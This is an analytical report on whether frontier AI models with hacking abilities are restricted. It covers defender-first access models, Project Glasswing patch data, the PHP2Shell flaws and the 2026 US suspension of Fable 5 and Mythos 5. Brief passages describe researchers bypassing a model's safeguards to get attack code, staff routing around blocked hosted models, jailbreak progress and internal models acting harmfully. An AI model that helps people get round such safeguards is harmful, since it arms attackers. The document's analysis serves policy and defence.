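This game depends on weekly chances of success that nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimate them by simulating a panel of five experts: a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. In each role, GPT-5.1 used benchmark results and the developers' own safety reports to estimate how often each model would succeed at each step.

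To test how much errors in these estimates mattered, the researchers drew 150 random sets of values for each of four model upgrades, basing the spread of values on how much the panel disagreed. Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws. This makes the conclusion look more secure than it is, because the panel was one model playing five roles. The roles share the model's training and probably many of its mistakes, so their disagreement is a poor measure of how wrong they might all be.

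The length of the window also depends on how much delay costs the developer, and there are no public data on this. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs and chose one at which the developer faces a real trade-off. At that cost, the best window falls from 24 weeks to 12 if there is only one flaw. They say the model can identify a strategy but not a precise duration.

Two other assumptions favour early access. One is that a single defender represents everyone who needs protection, so no one is left out of the programme. The other is that the attacker must use the old model until the window closes and cannot steal the new one or switch to a rival's. The more reliable finding is the qualitative one that defenders need a better model than attackers just to keep up, because they have more steps to complete and must wait for users.

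### Whom a restriction delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops the assumption that attackers cannot get a comparable model. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a restricted model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a model released abroad. A small hospital or a volunteer software maintainer may have none of these options. A restriction could therefore delay defenders more than the attackers it is aimed at.

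Commey gives each group a substitute-acquisition rate, written λ, which is its constant chance per year of obtaining an adequate substitute. The average wait is 1/λ years. A group's total rate is the sum of its rates for each route. If attackers had a rate of 0.60 through open-weight releases, 0.20 through intermediaries and 0.15 through theft, their total would be 0.95, and a developer that made theft impossible would lower it only to 0.80.

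In Commey's main example, the yearly rate λ at which a group gets a substitute is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release gives everyone access, so it raises a group's chance of having access at one year by e^(−λ).

| Group | Chance of access after one year of restriction | Increase from immediate release |
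|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunists with no substitute | Almost none | Nearly 100 percentage points |

On these numbers, restriction reduces access more for defenders than for sophisticated attackers. But it reduces access most for opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not or could not seek out a substitute. Whether release does more good than harm therefore depends heavily on how many opportunists there are and how much damage each could do.

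Release can also help sophisticated attackers more than defenders. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at only 0.2, release would add 82 percentage points for attackers and 22 for defenders. Even when attackers find substitutes faster, release can help them more if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. Commey chose all these rates for illustration, so the example shows only that restriction could backfire.

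It also bears less directly on products like Fable 5. Commey compares restriction only with open-weight releases, and a model that the developer hosts and monitors counts as controlled access.

### How long a head start needs to be

Commey also considers a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get a model before the public does. The window gives those defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

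Suppose the defenders finish at a constant rate of μ a year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the window lasts τ years. The chance that defenders finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt)dt, and the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window, from 0 to τ, gives:

chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

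The first factor, μ/(μ + λ), is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute if there is no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. If the attackers' rate is 0.95 a year and the defenders' is an illustrative 2 a year, an average of six months to deploy, defenders finish first within a three-month window about 35% of the time and within a one-year window about 64% of the time. They would do so about half the time within the 24-week window that Landolt and colleagues favour.

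| Average time to put protection in place | Three-month window | One-year window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Six months | 35% | 64% | 68% |
| Two years | 10% | 26% | 34% |

Withholding a model for longer helps defenders only up to a point. Those who need two years on average to repair their software would probably be too late even if the developer never released the model, and those who need two weeks would gain almost nothing from withholding it beyond three months. Helping defenders repair software faster may therefore improve their odds more than withholding the model for longer.

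### How soon attackers find substitutes

Open-weight models are the substitutes whose timing is easiest to observe. Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5. Its weights became public in November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five months after it released Mythos 5.

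If attackers could use an open model as soon as it appeared, a lag of four to seven months would correspond to a rate of 1.7 to 3 a year, much higher than Commey's 0.95. For defenders who take six months on average, the chance that a one-year window succeeds would fall from 64% to between 40% and 53%.

Attackers may need longer than that, because they also need hardware to run a model after downloading it. For Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, Moonshot AI recommended at least 64 specialised processors, which would put it out of reach of many small criminal groups. Commey's formula also assumes that a substitute is as likely to arrive in the first week as in the fiftieth, whereas substitutes tend to arrive in sudden releases. But the main limit is the defenders' own speed. Even if no attacker could find a substitute during a three-month window, defenders who take six months on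 average would finish within it only 39% of the time.

Other developers of closed models catch up sooner, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's safeguards still limited attackers' access to that capability, so the rival model did not end the delay for everyone.

Defenders can download open weights on the same day as attackers, which makes it less certain that defenders are slower to find substitutes. In July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff already had access to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves, and used it to examine more than 17,000 recorded events.

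The cost of a given capability also falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A typical run by GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range used $429 of computing. If hacking costs fell at the same pace, that would drop to about $33 a year later. Costs already varied widely between models in the AI Security Institute's figures for July, which Commey cites. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the two may not have achieved the same results.

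Cheaper models help both attackers and defenders search for flaws. They help less when a maintainer has to check that a patch does not break anything, or when a hospital has to schedule time to install it. Falling prices could therefore shift the balance towards attackers even when everyone pays the same.

### Whether defenders used the time

Companies that own their code moved quickly. In the first month of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. The security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual in its next release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

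The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software had a harder time. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to these projects, and maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average could include only the flaws maintainers had already patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes.

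Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found in open-source software since November 2025. The totals below are from 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
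| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once a fix has landed, so many users may still be running the old version. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, which would make the true number of patches somewhat higher. Anthropic had delayed many of its reports because people must check the findings first, and it lacked the capacity to check and report them all. When a comparable model became available for anyone to download that month, most of the open-source flaws Anthropic knew about had no known patch.

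In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic has published more since then, but Garrity found in September that its dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger showed 202. Two months later, Anthropic lowered several of its totals after finding that many reports were duplicates.

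The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. If the maintainers are right, attackers have fewer serious flaws to exploit, but Project Glasswing has also prevented less harm than Anthropic's early figures implied.

Some defenders fixed flaws quickly without the restricted model. Customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code. This suggests that, for many defenders, the shortage of people to review and repair code mattered more than access to the best model.

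### The PHP emergency of October 2026

According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, security researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, so in October defenders everywhere had to react at once.

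PHP's developers knew of the flaws by 12 October, when they reserved official identification numbers for them, and released patches on 21 October. Word leaked before the patches came out, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempt to exploit the flaws to 17 October. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) recounts how warnings spread quickly through the news and social media when the patches were released. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes advice to consider taking websites offline until they could be patched, and a PHP developer's warning that only installing the patch would give real protection.

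Defenders and attackers both moved quickly once the patches came out. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes mass patching worldwide, and Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that attempted attacks reached the millions within about a day. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, describes the attackers' initial success as limited. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, published several days later, gives a similar account.

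GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives a rough measure of attacks after the patches. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, recorded about 209,000 attempts against its decoy systems in the first week. Only two succeeded, both from the same address on 28 October. That day, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network connected to the US government.

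Administrators who installed the patch within a few days were therefore ahead of most attackers, but not the most skilled ones. Irei asks whether the alarm was justified. The small number of known breaches cannot settle this, since the flaws may have been hard to exploit, or the alarm may have led defenders to act in time.

The episode is an encouraging sign that defenders can move fast when a threat is famous and one update removes it. Few of the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's backlog will get that kind of attention. Nobody has established which models the attackers used or whether a restriction slowed them down, so the episode is not direct evidence about restricting models.

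### Whether the protection is worth the benefits postponed

A restriction that protects some software also delays useful work in other fields, and may deprive users of privacy, competition and control over their own systems. Commey's full model measures these losses on the same scale as the harm from attacks and compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

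The paper finds that each of the four policies is optimal for some parameter values. Open weights with minimal restrictions are best when opportunistic misuse is very low, because safeguards then hinder honest users and deter hardly anyone. Open weights with safeguards are best when misuse is moderate, because many casual attackers will not bother to remove the safeguards, though sophisticated ones can. The defender-first window is best when misuse is higher. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

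In Commey's main example, the defender-first window narrowly beats open weights with safeguards. The best length for the window is 1.72 years, but the model allows no more than two, and Commey warns against treating the figure as a recommendation. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards rank first in 44%, the defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. The share for controlled access falls to 8% with narrower ranges for the assumptions and rises to 32% with wider ones.

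The result depends at least as much on the value placed on delayed benefits as on how quickly attackers get a comparable model. Controlled access is the better choice in 31.5% of cases when the benefits of release are in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 6.5% when they are in the highest quarter. Two people could therefore agree about how soon criminals will have such a model and still disagree about whether to withhold the original.

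Commey lists six quantities that researchers would need to measure before the model could guide a real decision. They include how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm opportunists would do. The numbers from Project Glasswing are only partial evidence of how fast defenders work, because a patch protects nobody until users install it. The harm from opportunists is harder to observe while an AI model remains restricted. It matters most once sophisticated attackers have a substitute, because the added risk of a release then comes mainly from people who had no other access.

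Commey recommends that developers tie early access to concrete milestones, such as tested patches, protected systems and coverage of widely used open-source components. Outsiders could then check whether a head start was improving protection. By autumn 2026, Glasswing's record by that standard was good for some companies that maintain their own software and poor for much open-source software. That record supports spending more on maintainers at least as strongly as it supports restricting access for longer.

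### Why biology is different

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. When a defender finds one and users install the patch, no attacker can use it against them. But in biology, a scientist can learn from a model how a virus could become more dangerous without learning how to stop it.

Biological defences also take much longer to put in place than a software update. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most of the world took far longer. Measures that work against many diseases, such as better ventilation and earlier detection of outbreaks, take years to fund and build. If defenders took five years on average and attackers found substitutes at Commey's rate of 0.95 a year, a one-year window would succeed only 12% of the time, and even an unlimited one would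 succeed only 17% of the time.

Some of the knowledge that a restricted model would withhold may already be available from other models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an August 2025 test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. These results suggest that withholding one company's model would not keep this kind of knowledge scarce, although Anthropic's trials with biologists showed that a high score on such a test does not mean a model can guide someone through the laboratory work.

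The argument for restricting biological capabilities therefore has to depend more on keeping the number of people who could attempt an attack as low as possible for as long as possible than on giving defenders a few months' head start. An engineered epidemic could kill people in every country and nobody could undo it, so each year without one is valuable even if defences have barely improved. In Commey's model, large irreversible losses and a low defensive value from wider access both count against releasing an AI model's weights.

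This justifies a lasting restriction, but drug researchers would then lose the model's help for years unless they could get vetted access. The restriction would also work much better against some people than others. Zhang distinguishes potential attackers by their skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A patient, well-funded group can wait for a substitute or hire specialists. A lone individual with little training is more likely to give up, or to fail in the laboratory even with a model's help.

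## Who is shut out, and who should decide

When a developer gives some defenders a model early, it makes others wait. Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Critics objected that it had favoured large American firms and that no private company should decide who can defend themselves. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers.

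### Defenders who had to wait

All eleven launch partners of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for early users, were based in the United States. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported in late April that other US banks also had access, while European banks were still waiting. Euro-area finance ministers met on 4 May to discuss Mythos, which none of their governments could use, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. Germany's central bank had argued that European banks could not realistically test their systems against an attacker with Mythos unless they had it too.

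The White House shared responsibility for the delay with Anthropic, because it had spent several weeks blocking the company's plan to admit about 70 more organisations. Officials worried about misuse and doubted that the facilities and monitoring for a larger group existed yet. They were less cautious about the government's own use, since the National Security Agency (NSA) already had the model and the Treasury had asked for it. The Next Web also reports that unauthorised users got into Mythos through private channels soon after the launch. The breach was small, but it gave those users access before any euro-area government had it.

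Unlike regulators who wanted wider access at once, FINMA, which supervises Swiss banks, warned that broad and immediate access would endanger the banks because the model's findings could overwhelm incident-response staff. The backlog of unpatched open-source flaws supports this warning, since finding flaws helps an organisation only if it has people to fix them.

Anthropic responded to the charge of exclusion mainly by widening access in stages. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose the roughly 150 organisations, from more than 15 countries, that it admitted in June. Many were companies or non-profits whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

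Few hospitals, universities or small businesses could meet that standard. They still benefit when a supplier fixes software they use, and one patch can protect thousands of hospitals. A patch doesn't fix a hospital's own forgotten accounts or exposed passwords, but cheaper models can find many weaknesses of that kind. Being denied the best model therefore probably harmed small organisations less than critics feared, at least while attackers mostly exploited known weaknesses.

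The scale of the programme is harder to defend. Anthropic itself expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview after the June expansion, which is at best one in a thousand of those expected to need such tools. Anthropic began to close this gap in October, when it opened its lowest tier of vetted access to individuals.

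The best defence of Anthropic making these choices itself is that nobody else was ready to make them in April. The UK's AI Security Institute could measure the model's hacking ability but had no authority over its release. The US government took eight weeks to issue an order on testing such models, and reportedly didn't finish the framework for carrying it out until August. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* blames legislators for acting on too few of the many proposals they had received over the years. This defence justifies a company making the decision in an emergency, but not as a permanent arrangement.

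### The Stimson Center's case against consolidation

*We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign policy institute in Washington, objects more broadly to restriction as a lasting policy. It argues that rivals will soon catch up, and that a few companies and agencies will meanwhile have gained control over who can use powerful AI. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos as the first model of its kind.

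The prediction about rivals held up well. Stimson cited researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. It expected an open equivalent of Mythos within a year. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than five months later.

Stimson also argues that restriction diverts money and attention from resilience, meaning better patching and stronger defences. It cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. The proposed cut is evidence of neglect, but Stimson does not show that restricting models caused it. Project Glasswing used a restricted model to repair software, so a government or company can pursue both policies. As Stimson acknowledges, Anthropic also donated money and model usage credits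 to support this kind of work. Credits help maintainers find flaws, but maintainers already have a backlog of repairs, so donations that pay for people's work are more useful to them.

The argument about power is stronger. According to Stimson, when Fable 5 came out on 9 June, it switched users to a weaker model without telling them if their requests looked like distillation. AI researchers accused Anthropic of hampering open-source research and misleading its customers. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June. The episode showed that the company hosting a model can give users worse answers without their knowledge.

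Governments can also abuse control over access. Before the June order, Anthropic had clashed with the administration over military use of its models, and according to the Miami Herald, the government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist. Stimson argues that a government with the power to restrict models for safety can also use it to punish their developers, and that other countries may choose Chinese models if Washington can cut off American ones. It does not claim to know that the June order was retaliation.

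Stimson supports continuing to develop powerful open models, partly because many outsiders can then look for faults in them. The strongest published counterargument comes from Toh and Jain, who propose tiers of access to AI but do not discuss Stimson's article. Even if outsiders find a fault in an open model, nobody can make the people who have downloaded it install a fix. Toh and Jain add that people alter open models, combine them and publish the results, so a safety test of the original reveals little about the versions in use. They accept, however, that open weights reduce dependence on a few providers.

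This is a good answer to misuse but not to concentrated power. If only a few companies can run the best models, keeping the weights closed strengthens their position. Toh and Jain propose that public bodies control access instead of developers, so it matters how well a government handles that role.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government first used such control over a model already on sale in June 2026.

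| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government testing of frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 |
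| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. It made no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off access for Americans too.

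Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. They lost access to it for 19 days, though they could still use the company's other models. Businesses also had to find out whether their software depended on Fable 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that an internal tool could break the rules by passing a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

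The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic repeated the test on eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, and all eight could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic's result is correct, the reported bypass added almost no marginal risk.

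The government's account differs. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, testified about the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from the same centre tested Fable 5's safeguards, as launched and after the company strengthened them, and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. A person close to Anthropic also told reporters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before release.

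Anthropic's account is more detailed and fits what was known about other models, but it comes from the company that stood to lose most. Four House members, two Republicans and two Democrats, wrote to Lutnick to ask for the technical evaluations behind the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other models with the same ability remained unrestricted and whether anyone had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

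Commerce loosened the order on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. He wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). Four days later he lifted the remaining controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

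### Whether the order was lawful

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Commerce relied on. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

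BIS does this with a private notice called an "is informed" letter. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Using one against an AI model was new, and it raised at least three legal problems.

The letter applied much more widely than the danger it cited. It used a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to restrict every foreign person, including a teacher in Canada or Japan. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking ability gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds.

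It is also doubtful that answering a foreign user's question counts as an export. The user receives text, not the model's weights or code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS did not already have that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible government reply, that foreigners could use the answers to train a copy, and responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules for foreigners inside the United States do not cover that version.

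The third problem is procedural. The House members asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

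### Voluntary testing backed by a threat

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), had set out a much milder approach. It calls for agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The head of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also addresses some complaints about exclusion by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools and, where appropriate, these models.

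After 12 June, a developer had good reason to doubt that it could refuse a government request. OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wide release. At the July hearing, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's procedure.

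That remark is the clearest support for the argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary only in name. Dean Ball, who had advised the same administration on AI, similarly called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

The government kept its finished framework private. Nolan (2026) reported that critics feared officials were quietly deciding who would get a head start in the AI race. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, gives a hypothetical example of what secrecy could allow, in which the government names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has reported such abuse, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice it if the rules were secret.

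The critics mostly accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release, and the remaining disagreement is over who holds that power and how openly they must use it. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supported a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the summer, wanted to place oversight in a civilian agency rather than the national security establishment.

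### What the rules require before a release

Three other sets of rules bear on the decision to release a model, and two of them leave it to the developer.

| Rules | What the developer must do | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee | The developer |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released | The developer |
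| European Union's code of practice | Release a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and report on it to the EU's AI Office | The developer, or the European Commission under the AI Act |

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its controls, which cover what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it breaks into other systems unprompted. An outside auditor assesses whether each company's controls work, and a board committee makes sure staff fix any problems. None of these controls specify when a model is too dangerous to release or who should get it first. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

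SB 53 has legal force but does not set a limit on risk. It requires a large developer to explain how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. California can fine the company up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework. This makes it harder for a company to quietly abandon its promises, but barely constrains one that promised little. The fine is also small for a company that earns billions of dollars a year.

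The EU's code comes closest to a rule about release. Companies that sign it agree to define in advance the level of systemic risk they will accept, and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it. They must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. The company still judges whether the risk is acceptable, but the European Commission can demand that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to Meta.

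### Who could decide instead

A developer that decides alone can act quickly, and it knows its model better than anyone else. Anthropic did not need permission to withhold Mythos Preview, and requiring permission would be a mistake. Release is different because the developer earns the revenue while other people bear much of the risk. Toh and Jain point out that nobody independent checks the result when developers classify their own models.

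Outside evaluators such as the AI Security Institute fill part of that gap, but Anthropic released Fable 5 even though the Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Evaluators of this kind can inform a decision but cannot change it unless the developer agrees, and they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model at all. (Evaluators who work inside a company see more, but they belong to the debate about slowing development.)

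An industry body could at least make companies' judgements consistent. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique in the Amazon report would have scored very low on the first measure, so an agreed scale might have prevented the dispute. The signatories of the White House Accord also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These companies are well placed to agree on technical measures, but not to decide which of their rivals or customers should have access, because they compete with one another and with smaller developers outside the group.

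A national regulator can bind every developer in its country, even an unwilling one. Toh and Jain consider rules set by regulators authoritative but slow and coarse. The June order was fast, arriving three days after Fable 5's release, but extremely coarse. It was fast partly because Commerce skipped steps that might have caught its mistakes, such as consulting other agencies and giving Anthropic time to respond. A regulator could keep most of that speed if it could impose a short emergency halt under published criteria but had to justify the halt to a court within days. In June, this would have protected the public from a serious bypass, and it probably would have ended the suspension sooner if the evidence was as weak as Anthropic said.

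Toh and Jain would go further and have an independent evaluation body assign every AI system to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and training | Open to anyone, including anonymous users, with open weights |
| AI for Exploration | Research and development | Registration, identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises |
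| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations only, with full records and no public weights |

The body would assess a system's capability, how independently it can act, how serious the consequences are in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The system would go in the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational. Independence alone can push a system towards the top tier, for example if it works for long periods with authority to act on other systems. National AI safety institutes would run the scheme in their own countries.

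This would take the choice away from companies with a financial interest in it, but it could shut out more people. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and in this scheme good safeguards mainly improve the terms of access within a tier. Applied strictly, the rules would therefore seem to take Fable 5 away from the general public and reserve it for vetted organisations. The public might also lose access to many coding agents, because they work for hours unsupervised. Anthropic's approach of selling a powerful model with its most dangerous uses blocked gives far more people access, provided the blocks hold. An independent body could supervise that approach too, by judging the safeguards and the vetting instead of sorting whole models into tiers.

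National bodies also leave foreign users without a say. The June order cut off people around the world who could neither vote against it nor easily challenge it. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch" and concluded that the EU needed its own AI. Toh and Jain propose an international standards body for access across borders, modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards that let computers communicate over the internet. Companies follow those standards because otherwise their products would not work with anyone else's. A developer that ignored a standard on access would face no such penalty and might win customers by offering more.

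An international arrangement would therefore need governments, including China's, to enforce it. Otherwise, even if regulators elsewhere decided who may use Fable or GPT-6, people could still download a Chinese model with similar hacking capabilities.

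## Models withheld from the public but used inside the company

Rules about access mostly apply when a developer offers a model to someone else. A developer that withholds a model can still train it, test it and use it on its own projects. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally by 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it.

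In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains.

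### What withholding a model prevents

An unreleased model can still be dangerous, because misuse by outsiders is only one of the ways it can cause harm.

| Danger | When it can arise | Effect of withholding the model |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | After release or theft | Reduces it, because fewer people can use the model |
| Harmful action by the model itself | During training, testing or any later use | Does not prevent it inside the company |
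| A hidden lead for the developer | While the developer uses a better model than anyone else has | Prolongs it |

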